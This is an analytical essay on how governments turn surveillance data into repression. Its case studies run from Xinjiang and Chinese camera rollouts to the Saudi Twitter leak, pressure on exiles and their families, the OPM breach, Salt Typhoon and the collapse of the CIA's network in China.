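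The official also said that the checks became perfunctory because officers had far too many alerts. They would ask a villager whether he had been working in his fields all week and close the case when he said yes. This is one person's account, but it suggests that the platform produced more data than its users could take seriously.

Xinjiang is also hard to reconcile with Kalyvas's prediction that punishment falls under complete control. The authorities had about as much control as any government gets, and most people on the Aksu list seem to have done nothing violent or illegal, yet detentions soared. The prediction depends on rulers punishing people for resisting and stopping when resistance ends. Officials in Xinjiang detained people for what they might do later, so obedience gave little protection.

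More data also extended the police's reach somewhat. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim spent several weeks in a police detention centre. About a week after his release, he set off an alarm when he walked into a shopping mall, and the police took him to the station and advised him to stay at home. Without the list behind the alarm, nobody at the mall would have known who he was. A checkpoint with a good database both identifies people and helps the police reach them, although the formula for expected harm treats these as separate steps.

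Data can also help a government control its own police. The Population Studies and Training Center's *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (2026) summarises an argument by its affiliate Han Zhang. In Zhang's view, information does not prevent protest unless local police and neighbourhood workers act on it, and governments used to have little idea whether they did. The Xinjiang app records officers' GPS positions when they file information and scores officials on their tasks, though some evidently still cheated.

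### Cameras and political prisoners

In the rest of China, police were not filling camps, and the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance programme, allows a better test because it reached different counties at different times. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) studies this rollout. The project's first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and ticket offices. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The government later added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties and city districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

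Xu compared the change in places that had a system with the change over the same years in places that did not. In the camera pilots, the police took about 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year than Xu would otherwise have expected. The average was 0.13, so Xu describes the increase as almost a doubling. With a more cautious method that leaves out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, the estimated increase is 0.04. After the first phase, local spending on police, prosecutors and courts rose by 4 to 12 percent relative to other places, depending on the method.

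Neither measure is very good. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, such as catching burglars. The prisoner data come from a US congressional commission's database, which relies on human rights groups hearing about each case, and Xu had only 4,531 usable detentions for the whole of China over 12 years. Some of the increase could be due to activists in the pilot cities getting better at publicising arrests.

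However, the two groups of counties had nearly identical trends before the cameras arrived, and Xu found no sign that the authorities had chosen pilot counties because of past political arrests there. This comparison is fairly close to the ideal test, in which a police force gets more data on a date it did not choose.

Xu's main estimate comes to about 60 extra known prisoners a year across all 660 pilot areas. Officials in southern Xinjiang sent 250 times that many people to the camps in a single week. The new cameras seem to have made a large relative difference to the few people local police wanted to arrest, but a change in the government's aims made a far larger difference in Xinjiang.

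By 2017 the pilot counties no longer had more political prisoners than the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most of the dissidents, or that people had learned to hide from surveillance. Kalyvas's theory suggests that some had given up. Another possible explanation is that the other counties were installing their own cameras by then.

People the police left alone may also have lost out, because welfare spending grew more slowly in places with the first-phase system. Xu's explanation is that a government unable to identify its committed opponents has to keep everyone else reasonably content so they won't join a revolt. Once it can identify the opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on the rest.

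Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied protest rather than arrests. They matched 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with the authorities' contracts for facial recognition, and found that local security agencies bought more of it in the quarter after an episode of unrest. Because agencies were buying the technology where they expected trouble, simply comparing places with and without it wouldn't show whether it worked. The researchers instead looked at weather that makes unrest more likely, and found that it had a smaller effect on unrest where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference.

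This is clever, but the counts of unrest are rough. Only about a quarter of the events were protests, and the rest were demands and threats, such as a threatened boycott. The counts also come from news reports, and police who are good at preventing protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news, although Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest.

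It is also unclear how facial recognition reduced unrest. The police may have detained organisers beforehand, which would raise arrest figures, or people may have stayed at home because they knew the cameras could identify them, which would keep the figures down. Agencies that bought more of the technology later hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, so the technology may have replaced some of the street-level work that Zhang considers essential.

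### Finding a name for a face

Facial recognition makes the most obvious difference when the police have a picture of someone but not their name. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester then in custody. Police officers monitoring the internet found pictures of him on Telegram. A week later they arrested him in the metro, and a court fined him 20,000 roubles, then about €280, for demonstrating without giving notice.

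Glukhin took his case to the European Court of Human Rights. He could not prove that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use, but the government did not deny it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the court accepted his account and ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression.

The police could have arrested Glukhin at any time, and his protest was public. They only needed to know who he was, and a single match between a photograph and a database was enough to identify him. In the earlier example, the police needed a phone number for the same reason, because the writer had used a false name.

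Facial recognition played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of other Russian protesters, according to a 2023 Reuters review of more than 2,000 court cases. Police had detained most of them in 2021, after they took part in demonstrations. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the authorities also began using the metro's cameras to stop people before they could protest. An arrest over one demonstration could put someone on a watch list for the next, so earlier arrests supplied some of the data for later ones. Court files probably understate the use of facial recognition, because police often don't have to explain how they found someone.

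Iran enforces its dress code for women with simpler technology. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission described Nazer, an app that lets police and approved members of the public report a woman in a car for not wearing a headscarf. They enter the licence plate, the place and the time, and the system texts a warning to the car's registered owner. The police can impound the car of anyone who ignores the warning. Iranian police could always stop a car and question the people in it, but with the app and the vehicle register they can threaten far more people than they could stop on the road, without arresting anybody.

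### Killing with and without information

In Russia and the Chinese pilot counties, police with better data caught more of the people they were looking for. In a civil war, though, a government with less data may kill more people. The political scientist Anita Gohdes collected reports of killings in the Syrian war and sorted them by whether the killers had targeted particular people. The government did more targeted killing where internet access was better, and its violence was more indiscriminate where access was poor.

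According to the blogger abuaardvark's review of Gohdes's book *Repression in the Digital Age*, a government that shuts down the internet makes it harder for activists to organise and to get news of the violence out. But the government also loses a source of information about who its opponents are, and it may lash out at everybody who could be one.

Gohdes's finding is a correlation. The government may have cut the internet because it was about to shell a town, in which case the planned attack would explain both the blackout and the indiscriminate deaths. Internet access is also only a stand-in for surveillance, since nobody outside the security services knows how much they were reading. Witnesses also have more trouble reporting how someone died during a blackout.

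If she is right, though, surveillance that endangers an activist may protect her neighbours. The activist is safest when the security services have never heard of her, but if they know exactly who she is, the army has less reason to bomb the whole street. A count of total deaths could therefore make surveillance look beneficial even while it helps the government kill its opponents.

### Few arrests can be a bad sign

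Arrest counts can also understate harm in peacetime. By the late 1980s the Stasi, East Germany's security service, had well over 100,000 informers in a country of fewer than 17 million people. By then it increasingly relied on covert harassment rather than arrests, such as spreading rumours about dissidents and wrecking their careers.

The economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch looked for damage that arrest records would not show. The density of informers varied between districts, partly because the Stasi's district offices ran their own operations, so the economists compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border. After reunification, people on the side with more informers trusted one another and public institutions less, earned less and were more often unemployed. The comparison assumes that nothing else of lasting importance changed at those borders,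 which is more plausible in a centrally planned economy than elsewhere.

Informers were people's friends and colleagues, so cameras may not do the same damage to trust. Xu's *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (2020) reports an experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both digital and in-person surveillance discouraged civic participation, because the students feared that the government would target them, but digital surveillance was less likely to lower their trust in other people. These results come from survey answers, which are weaker evidence than behaviour. Still, if fear keeps students out of civic life, the police have no reason to arrest them, and the harm does not appear in arrest figures.

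A government can also punish people without arresting them. In 2004 the Venezuelan government obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove President Hugo Chávez, and it distributed them to officials with a simple program called Maisanta. According to research Xu cites, the earnings of the people on the list fell by 5 percent and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. No police force could have arrested several million people, but the list let officials punish many of them mildly and with little effort.

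A low number of political arrests is hard to interpret. If Kalyvas is right about compliance, police who have frightened everyone into obedience will arrest few opponents, and so will police in a free country, who don't want to arrest them. To tell the two countries apart, one has to look at what people dare to do, for example whether they protest or criticise officials by name. Arrests are a better measure soon after the police get new data, before people have adapted. Even a real fall in repression can come from better surveillance. According to other research that Xu cites, the security service in communist Bulgaria was able to replace mass repression with selective arrests because it had learned so much about individuals.

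### How many people, and which ones

Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, of whom 200 are active opponents of the government, and the police have orders to detain 1,000 people. If the police know nothing about the residents, they will detain about two opponents by chance. With a perfect list, they will detain all 200 and fill the other 800 places with anyone they like. The list raises an opponent's risk of detention from 1 percent to 100 percent and slightly lowers everyone else's, but the number of detainees stays the same. Xinjiang's quotas worked roughly this way, except that the list was far from perfect and the authorities treated almost any oddity as opposition.

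If the police instead have no quota and detain only the opponents they can identify, a better list means more arrests, up to 200. Xu's pilot counties and the Moscow metro look more like this case. If the arrests then frighten other people into silence, the number of arrests will fall again, although the town will be no freer.

More data therefore makes a great deal of difference under a single police force, which contradicts the strong claim about coercive reach. An opponent the police can't identify is fairly safe from a targeted arrest, however powerful the police are. But the total number of townspeople who end up in custody depends at least as much on the authorities' aims as on the data they hold.

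In most of these cases, a reliable link between a trace and a named person also mattered more than the volume of data. The police had a photograph of Glukhin, the petitioner's train booking or an Iranian driver's licence plate, and a database supplied the name. Such a database has to cover many people but can hold very little about each. Xinjiang's much more detailed files seem mainly to have given officials more grounds for calling someone suspicious, which they needed because they had so many detention places to fill.

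## What happens to people abroad when their home government gets their data?

According to US prosecutors, two Twitter employees looked up the private details of Saudi government critics on the government's behalf in 2014 and 2015. Some lived in Riyadh and others in Canada or the United States. The government therefore got the same kind of data at about the same time on people it could arrest and people it couldn't. Few other cases so nearly separate the effect of a government's reach from the effect of the data it holds.

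### The leak from Twitter

Ahmad Abouammo handled Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East. The appeals court's opinion in his case, reprinted in the US Supreme Court's *Joint Appendix* (2026), describes how Bader Binasaker, a close aide to the future crown prince Mohammed bin Salman, recruited him. In December 2014 Binasaker gave him a luxury watch in London and then emailed him a dossier on @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. Over the next few weeks, Abouammo repeatedly opened the account in an internal tool that showed the user's email address, phone number and IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account in Abouammo's father's name and later sent two more payments of the same size.

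Ali Alzabarah, a Twitter engineer, allegedly looked at far more accounts. Claims Journal, republishing a 2020 Bloomberg investigation, puts the total for the two men at more than 6,000. Prosecutors say Alzabarah opened about 5,502 of them in a single day in June 2015. Twitter confronted him that December, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next day and soon got a job at the crown prince's foundation. According to the US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, there is a federal warrant for his arrest, which American police can't serve in Riyadh.

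A jury convicted Abouammo in 2022 of six charges, including fraud and acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and acquitted him of five others. He was sentenced to three and a half years and left prison in June 2025. A year later the Supreme Court overturned his conviction for faking an invoice to mislead the FBI, because prosecutors had tried him in California for something he did in Seattle. The ruling did not affect his other convictions, as Raymond (2026) reports in *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*.

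The trial judge found plenty of circumstantial evidence that Abouammo passed on what he had looked up, but no direct evidence. Alzabarah, who allegedly accessed most of the accounts, has never stood trial.

### An arrest in Riyadh

Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Saudi aid worker, lived in the United States for about six years. While there, he opened an anonymous Twitter account that mocked the royal family. He moved back to Saudi Arabia in late 2014, a few months before Alzabarah began looking up accounts.

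On March 12, 2018, the secret police took Abdulrahman al-Sadhan from his office at the Red Crescent in Riyadh. According to his family's lawsuit, they broke his hand and taunted him by saying it was the hand he tweeted with. At his trial in 2021, the prosecutor produced 200 printed tweets from the account, and the court gave him 20 years in prison and a 20-year travel ban. ALQST's *Appeal court upholds 20-year sentence for peaceful activist Abdulrahman al-Sadhan* reports that he lost his appeal. PEN America's *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan* lists him as still in custody in March 2026, with no contact with his family.

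In *Al-Sadhan v. Twitter Inc* (2024), a judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that the leak had led to al-Sadhan's arrest. The judge reasoned that the Saudi government had not known who he was until it got his Twitter data. But US judges have to take the plaintiff's account as true at that stage of a lawsuit. The judge dismissed the case, partly because the family had sued too late, so nobody had to prove the connection.

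How the government linked al-Sadhan to the account remains unclear. His sister Areej says someone familiar with the US investigation told her his account was in the breach. He was arrested nearly three years after the leak, a delay the family attributes to Saudi Arabia often watching people for years before acting. In August 2017 Saud al-Qahtani, then an adviser to the crown prince, tweeted that a false name would protect nobody. He mentioned "technical ways" of tracing people and a "secret I'm not going to say". The secret could have been the Twitter employees, spyware or an informer. The government might also have got al-Sadhan's name through an official request, since the family's own complaint says Twitter granted 85 percent of the Saudi government's requests for information in late 2015.

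Human rights groups told Bloomberg about six arrested Saudis who had run anonymous or pseudonymous accounts. Gamal Eid, who ran one of the groups, thought at least five of the arrests were connected to the breach because of their timing. The timing is weak evidence, because the government was arresting many critics in 2017 and 2018 anyway. One of the six, the journalist Turki al-Jasser, was arrested three days after al-Sadhan, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Turki Al-Jasser*. Human Rights Watch's *Saudi Arabia executions surge in 2025* (2025) says he ran an anonymous account exposing royal corruption and the authorities executed him in June 2025. ADHRB's *The Execution of Turki Al-Jasser* (2025) links his case to the Twitter breach, but this too is an inference.

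If the leak did expose al-Sadhan, his case closely resembles the invented example of the writer in the capital. Saudi police could have arrested him from the day he came home, but until the leak they didn't know he was behind the account. The same record would have been much less dangerous to him if he had still been a student in America, where they couldn't arrest him.

Living in Riyadh probably made him easier to identify as well. Iyad el-Baghdadi, an Arab democracy activist in Norway, thinks the Saudis mainly wanted phone numbers. They could look up a Saudi number in the phone company's records or locate the phone from its calls. A Canadian number would have been less useful, because the Saudi government can't order a Canadian phone company to say whose it is. So a government's power over local companies can make people easier to identify as well as easier to arrest.

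In December 2015 Twitter warned a small group of users that "state-sponsored actors" might have targeted their accounts, without mentioning Saudi Arabia. Al-Sadhan says he never saw a warning. If he had seen one and understood it, he would have had more than two years to leave the country.

### Exiles in the same leak

Omar Abdulaziz had much less anonymity to lose, because he criticised the Saudi monarchy under his own name to over half a million followers. He had moved to Canada in 2009 and got asylum there in 2014. He alleged in his lawsuit that Alzabarah read his private Twitter data in the summer of 2015. The US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit in *Abdulaziz v. Twitter, Inc* (2021), partly because Abdulaziz had not shown that the breach caused his later troubles. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because he had sued too late, according to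 Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024).

The man in Riyadh is in prison and the man in Canada is free, which is consistent with the strong claim, but they differed in anonymity as well as location. These differences often go together, because a critic at home has more reason to use a false name. An anonymous critic in Canada would make a better comparison, but such a critic has good reasons not to come forward.

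Twitter's records could also harm an exile's friends. Ali al-Ahmed, a Saudi dissident in Washington, exchanged private messages with people in Saudi Arabia, many of whom used false names. "Some of them ended up dead or in jail," he told Bloomberg. He makes similar allegations in *Al-Ahmed v. Twitter, Inc* (2022), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. If he is right that the breach exposed them, the data in his account did the most damage to other people, and an estimate of his own risk would leave that damage out.

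### Reaching exiles through their families

A government can use coercion by proxy against exiles it cannot reach, by targeting their family and friends. According to Abdulaziz, Saudi officials questioned his father and one of his brothers after Alzabarah fled, and stopped the brother's financial assistance. In May 2018 two Saudi agents met Abdulaziz and told him to stop his activism and come home, but he refused. That summer the authorities arrested two of his brothers and dozens of his friends and associates, and he says they have tortured the brothers to put pressure on him.

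These details come from his own complaint. The case of Saad al-Jabri, a former Saudi intelligence official who also fled to Canada, is better documented. In March 2020 the Saudi authorities detained two of his grown children, and a court later sentenced one to nine years in prison and the other to six and a half. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published interviews with 105 people in 23 countries whom the Chinese government had targeted. Half of them said that officials had intimidated or questioned their relatives at home. The interviewees were not a random sample of exiles, but putting pressure on relatives is evidently common.

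A government needs very little data to coerce someone abroad through their relatives at home, a practice called coercion by proxy. Governments keep their own records of who is related to whom, so a name is usually enough. A leak that revealed the name of an anonymous critic in Toronto with parents in Riyadh could therefore do the critic great harm, even if no Saudi agent ever came near Canada.

Other exiles come within their government's reach when they go home. Saad Almadi, a Saudi-American living in Florida, flew to Riyadh in November 2021 to visit his family, and the police detained him over tweets he had posted in the United States. MENA Rights Group's *Saudi-American citizen sentenced again to 3 years in prison* reports that his sentence rose to 19 years on appeal. The authorities dropped the charges and released him in March 2023, but he later received a new three-year sentence.

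### Borrowing another country's police

Many exiles never go home, so a government may try to get the host country to arrest them. One way is through Interpol, which has no police of its own but passes requests between its 196 member countries. A Red Notice asks police everywhere to find someone and hold them for possible extradition. Interpol generally assumes its members' requests are reasonable, according to *Collaboration and Resistance* (Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan, 2026), an annual survey from the US research group Freedom House. It has 45 people to check other alerts and more than 10,000 Red Notices a year, which is roughly one notice per employee every working day.

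In May 2025 Interpol issued notices against Ivania Cruz and Rudy Joya, two Salvadoran human rights lawyers in Spain. It later revoked the notices as politically motivated, but both lawyers still had to fight extradition before Spain gave them asylum in 2026. Bad records can also stay in the system. Croatian police detained the Turkmen activist Niyazova on a Red Notice in 2022, and Polish border guards stopped her on the same notice in September 2025. Interpol invalidated it a few months later.

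Some host governments help other governments seize people they want. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for over a decade, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai deputy minister said that sending them back avoided retaliation from China. In November 2024 Kenyan police helped Ugandan agents seize the opposition politician Kizza Besigye, who had come to Nairobi for a book launch. He is now on trial for treason in Uganda. *Pro-democracy activists increasingly vulnerable to authoritarian governments in Asia* (Mahtani, 2026) reports that human rights groups describe a "swap market" in Southeast Asia. A government that takes part helps its neighbours pursue their critics and can get the same help in return.

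### Killings abroad

Where the local police won't help, governments sometimes hire criminals. In January 2025 a Thai gunman murdered a former Cambodian opposition legislator in Thailand. A court there jailed the gunman for life, and the police are still looking for two Cambodians, one with ties to the former prime minister Hun Sen. In July 2022 police arrested a man with a rifle near the Brooklyn home of the Iranian activist Masih Alinejad. In October 2025 a US court sentenced two leaders of a Russian criminal gang to 25 years each for plotting to murder her on behalf of Iran's government. Such plots need an address and some idea of the victim's routine, so location data is more useful to a government when its target is abroad than when the target is at home, where its police can ask around.

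The Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi was a close ally of Abdulaziz and lived in Virginia. In September 2018 he went to the Saudi consulate in Istanbul for papers he needed to marry, and officials told him to come back on October 2. Saudi agents flew in and killed him inside the building. International law barred Turkish police from entering without permission, so inside the consulate Saudi officials had nearly as much power over him as they would have had in Riyadh. The CIA concluded that the crown prince had ordered the killing.

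The crucial piece of information was the appointment, and Khashoggi supplied it himself. Exiles often can't avoid giving their government this kind of information, because only that government can renew their passports or certify that they are free to marry. Saudi agents had also put Pegasus spyware on Abdulaziz's phone in June 2018, while he and Khashoggi were working together on political projects. It could read his messages and switch on the microphone. The information it collected may have given the Saudi government a stronger motive to kill Khashoggi, but nobody has shown that it did.

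### Hacking exiles

A government can't search the home of someone living abroad, so it often hacks their devices instead. In March 2025 hackers sent senior members of the World Uyghur Congress, an exile organisation based in Munich, a doctored copy of a Uyghur-language word processor. Citizen Lab found that the program could send information about the computer to the hackers and install more malware. It was not very sophisticated, but the hackers knew their targets well. They posed as a partner organisation and chose software the recipients had good reason to want. China's security agencies also buy hacking from private contractors such as i-Soon.

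Of the 105 people in the journalists' study, 19 reported suspicious messages or attempts to hack them, far fewer than reported pressure on relatives. That may be partly because good spyware is hard to notice. Abdulaziz learned about the infection only when Citizen Lab told him.

Sometimes agents use force to get the data. In January 2025, armed men in Nairobi briefly abducted Maria Sarungi Tsehai, a critic of Tanzania's president, and tried to get into her phone. Her movement blamed Tanzanian agents. A phone like hers is likely to hold the names of critics still in Tanzania, where the government can arrest them much more easily.

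### What the counts include

Freedom House recorded 126 incidents of transnational repression in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. It counts only direct physical acts, including detentions, deportations, assaults and killings, that are reported in the news or by human rights groups and international organisations. *Authoritarian Collaboration Fueled Transnational Repression in 2025* says the recorded incidents are probably only "a small fraction" of the real number. An earlier Freedom House report says its researchers did not systematically track digital harassment or coercion by proxy. The count is therefore not designed to include the arrests of Abdulaziz's brothers.

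The researchers also find some cases late. Freedom House's *Ten Findings from Ten Years of Data on Transnational Repression* gave a total of 1,219 cases up to the end of 2024. A year later the total was 156 higher, but only 126 of the added cases were from 2025. The other 30 or so must be older. Part of any rise in the count comes from people looking harder, though Schenkkan (2025) may well be right in *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* that authoritarian governments are targeting exiles in more places than ever.

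In 2025, 69 of the 126 recorded incidents took place in Southeast Asia and East Africa, while Europe had 14 and the Americas 10. Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126, and both usually require the host country's officials. From 2014 to 2024, host governments helped with 780 of the 1,219 recorded incidents, or 64 percent. An exile in Bangkok therefore has much more reason than one in Berlin to fear that local officials will help the home government.

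### How much safer is exile?

Moving to a democracy probably makes arrest or violence far less likely for a critic whose government already knows their name. How much less depends on how many exiles are at risk, which nobody knows. Suppose that 100,000 people in Europe and the Americas annoy their home governments enough to be possible targets. The 24 incidents that Freedom House recorded there in 2025 would then mean a risk of about 1 in 4,000 a year. If Freedom House hears of only one case in ten, the risk would be about 1 in 400.

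Suppose that the same people, saying the same things under their own names at home, would have a one in four chance of arrest each year. That is also a guess, too low for some countries and too high for others. On these numbers, exile makes them about 100 times safer, which is a reasonable middle guess but could easily be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The improvement is about tenfold if only 10,000 exiles are possible targets, and about a thousandfold if 100,000 are and Freedom House misses nothing.

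To judge how much exile protects people, it is important to compare exiles with people at home who say the same things. Exiles tend to speak more freely because they are safer, which gives their governments more reason to go after them. Comparing outspoken exiles with cautious people at home would therefore make exile look less protective than it is.

A few people are also in much greater danger than the average. Iranian agents had plotted to kidnap Alinejad before the plot to murder her, and a government that keeps trying may eventually succeed. In 2019 the Norwegian authorities took el-Baghdadi into protective custody, reportedly after a CIA warning. The police can protect a few well-known exiles this way, but hardly everyone who gets a threatening message.

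When people with close family at home go into exile, the harm may mostly shift to their relatives. In Canada, Al-Jabri was safe from the Saudi police, but his children were in prison in Saudi Arabia. If the formula for expected harm counts only his own detention, it will show a large improvement, though he probably wouldn't consider himself much better off.

Exile also protects people much less if the host country might send them back. The 40 Uyghur men had left China more than ten years before Thailand handed them over. Democracies also send people back, usually through their immigration systems. In 2025 the United States deported two Russians, a dissident and an army deserter, and the Russian authorities arrested both on arrival. The United States also sent dozens of asylum-seekers back to Iran, including Christian converts and people who had joined the Women, Life, Freedom protests. A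 legal aid group says that US immigration officers first let Iranian consular staff visit the detainees to persuade them to return, so Iran would have known exactly who was coming. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan could not find out what happened to the asylum-seekers after they landed in Iran.

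## What follows when a foreign intelligence service takes millions of records?

Governments that pursue exiles usually know whom they want, but foreign intelligence services also steal files on millions of people they have never heard of. Most of these people live in countries where the service's government has no police. If the strong claim about coercive reach is right, these thefts should lead to very little violence or detention, however much the files contain.

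### The US government's personnel files

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the US government's staff records, announced that hackers had stolen its files of background investigations. The government requires these checks for security clearances and many federal jobs. According to OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center*, the theft affected 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million who were not applicants themselves, mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The files list Social Security numbers, past addresses, relatives, acquaintances and any criminal record. About 5.6 million of them include fingerprints.

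US officials privately blamed China. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, publicly called it the "leading suspect" and added that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Sobel (2019), in *D.C. Circuit Rules That OPM Breach Victims Have Standing to Sue*, notes that the government did not formally accuse China. It may have held back partly because American agencies do the same thing. Clapper told senators, "We, too, practice cyberespionage," according to HeraldNet's *CIA pulled officers from Beijing after breach of federal personnel records*.

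The documented harm to individuals is small and hard to trace to the theft. Some employees who sued said that strangers had opened accounts or filed tax returns in their names. One said the FBI had told her that the Islamic State had her information. An appeals court let the employees sue, but Judge Stephen Williams dissented. *In re U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020) summarises his view that the hackers were obviously spies, who have little reason to commit credit card fraud. Sobel adds another of the judge's points, that in a group of 21.5 million some people will suffer identity theft anyway. If 1 percent of Americans do so in a given year, 215,000 people in the files would have been victims even without the hack.

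The case ended in a settlement that offered $63 million to people with provable losses. Government Executive's *Feds claims just 7% of available funds from OPM breach settlement* (2025) reports that just over 5,000 people received $4.8 million between them. They were about one in 4,400 of the 22.1 million people affected by this theft and a related one of personnel records. This number doesn't measure identity theft, because people could also claim for credit monitoring they had bought as a precaution. It may also be too low, since some victims complained that they couldn't document losses from more than seven years earlier. The government spent far more on prevention, signing contracts worth up to $756 million for identity protection, though its own auditors thought the level of insurance was probably unnecessary.

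The CIA pulled a number of officers out of the embassy in Beijing, where many of its officers pose as diplomats, because the stolen files could expose them. OPM held the background checks of real State Department employees, so Chinese analysts could compare the files with a list of embassy staff and suspect anyone without a file of being a spy.

Stolen records can expose spies who don't appear in them, but this takes a lot of data. Suppose an embassy has 200 real diplomats and 20 CIA officers posing as diplomats. If the thieves have files on every real diplomat, the 20 people without files are all spies. If they have files on only half of the diplomats, 120 people have no file, and only one in six of them is a spy.

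US officials also suspected that the files had exposed officers elsewhere. Foreign Policy's *China Used Stolen Data to Expose CIA Operatives in Africa and Europe* reports that, from about 2013, Chinese operatives quickly spotted undercover CIA officers on both continents, sometimes as soon as they had passed through passport control. Officials concluded that the Chinese had combined several stolen datasets. But according to the court case, the OPM theft took place between November 2013 and November 2014, which is probably too late to explain the first sightings. A former official told the magazine that US intelligence knew of the hack in 2012, and nobody seems sure when it began. Chinese intelligence had also stolen biometric data from Bangkok's international airport, which might have been enough to expose officers in some cases.

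Opinions differ on how much damage the theft did to American intelligence. A commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the country could "manage the losses", partly because the files couldn't expose officers who work without diplomatic cover. Republicans on the House oversight committee thought the damage "will never be truly known", according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. Chinese operatives are known to have followed American intelligence officers and spoiled their missions, and some officers had to leave their posts.

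### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is the name analysts gave to a group of hackers who broke into telephone networks. The FBI says they were working for Chinese intelligence, and investigators have tied the campaign to three Chinese companies. The campaign began in 2019, but American officials discovered it only in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 it had affected organisations in more than 80 countries.

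The hackers got into networks that serve most of the country and took records showing who had called or texted whom and when. The FBI counts more than a million of these records. The hackers targeted the calls and texts of far fewer people, a little over 100 Americans by the FBI's count, including Donald Trump. Newswav's *Chinese cyberattacks keep hitting the US* gives an earlier estimate of about 150 people whose phones they had breached. Many of the victims worked in government or politics, according to Fortune (2024).

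Nobody has publicly traced an arrest, an assault or a fraud to Salt Typhoon. The harm to the state is clearer, though officials said in December 2024 that they did not believe the hackers had obtained classified communications. TechRepublic's *Salt Typhoon Cyber Spies Breached 80+ Nations, FBI Warns* reports that the hackers also reached the "lawful intercept" systems, which phone companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. China could use a list of the numbers under surveillance to learn which of its spies the FBI had found.

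Two dozen government agencies jointly warned that the stolen data could help China track people's communications and movements around the world. They gave no example of someone China has harmed this way. The people most at risk are probably those in China who talk to the foreigners being tracked. If an American diplomat often calls someone in Shanghai, the diplomat is fairly safe, but the police can visit the person who answers.

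### The CIA's sources in China

In late 2010, Chinese authorities began to arrest and kill people who were spying for the CIA, and by the end of 2012 they had dismantled the agency's network. According to the first public account, carried by the Taipei Times (2017), they killed at least a dozen sources and killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 in all. Three former officials said the authorities shot one man in the courtyard of a government building, in front of his colleagues.

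Later counts are mostly higher. Foreign Policy's *Botched CIA Communications System Helped Blow Cover of Chinese Agents* (2018) put the number of executions at around 30, including people close to the sources. Its informants also said that China eventually killed every source it detained, which conflicts with the earlier report that some were imprisoned. Johnson's *CIA Has a China Problem* (2023) gives a total of about two dozen executed or imprisoned. These numbers come largely from unnamed officials, and the Chinese government has not confirmed them.

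The cause is also disputed. Some investigators blamed a traitor, and suspicion fell on Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a CIA officer who had left the agency in 2007. According to the Department of Justice, two Chinese intelligence officers approached Lee in April 2010, offered him $100,000 in cash and promised to take care of him "for life". Lee pleaded guilty to an espionage conspiracy and was sentenced to 19 years in prison. His lawyers said the government had never proved that the money came from China or that he had handed over any secrets. Former officials told Foreign Policy that he could not have done all the damage, because the CIA would not have let him know the sources' identities.

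They put more of the blame on the internet system that sources used to write to the CIA. The agency gave new sources a temporary version, in case they turned out to be double agents, and meant to keep it separate from the main system. But a mistake connected the two. When the FBI and the National Security Agency tested the temporary version, they found that an expert with access to it could get into the main one. Chinese intelligence could have obtained access by planting a double agent or seizing one source's computer. It could then have watched that person's meetings and found other sources, including some who didn't use the system.

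Iran had discovered a flaw in the system first and probably told China about it. Citizen Lab's *Statement on the fatal flaws found in a defunct CIA covert communications* (2022) concludes that "a motivated amateur sleuth" could have mapped the network while it was running. Its researchers started with one football website that an Iranian source had used before he spent seven years in prison, and used public records to find 885 related sites. These posed as news, weather or sports pages, and some had consecutive internet addresses registered to companies that apparently did not exist. A contractor, John Reidy, had warned the CIA about the weakness years earlier and lost his job in 2011, according to the National Security Archive (2018).

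Whichever explanation is right, the Chinese authorities needed very little data. A few names, or a way into one website, led to more physical harm than anyone has traced to 21.5 million personnel files. The strong claim predicts this, but the cases also differ in motive. The Chinese government had a strong motive to punish its own officials for treason and hardly any to hurt an American postal clerk. Because it had both more motive and more reach in the case of its own officials, the comparison can't show how much of the difference in harm is due to reach.

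A better comparison is between CIA officers and their sources, because Chinese counterintelligence badly wants to find both. It can lawfully do no more than expel an officer who has diplomatic immunity, but it killed many of the sources it identified. Even in this comparison, coercive reach isn't the only difference, since governments generally punish their own traitors more harshly than foreign spies.

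The closest comparison is between the sources who stayed in China and the few who escaped. The CIA mounted rescue operations, and its last officer to meet sources in China gave them large sums of cash to help them flee. The Chinese government also considered those who escaped traitors, but there is no public account of Chinese agents later killing any of them. Crossing the border may well have saved their lives. However, they might have had time to escape because the authorities had not yet identified them, in which case gaps in the data also helped protect them.

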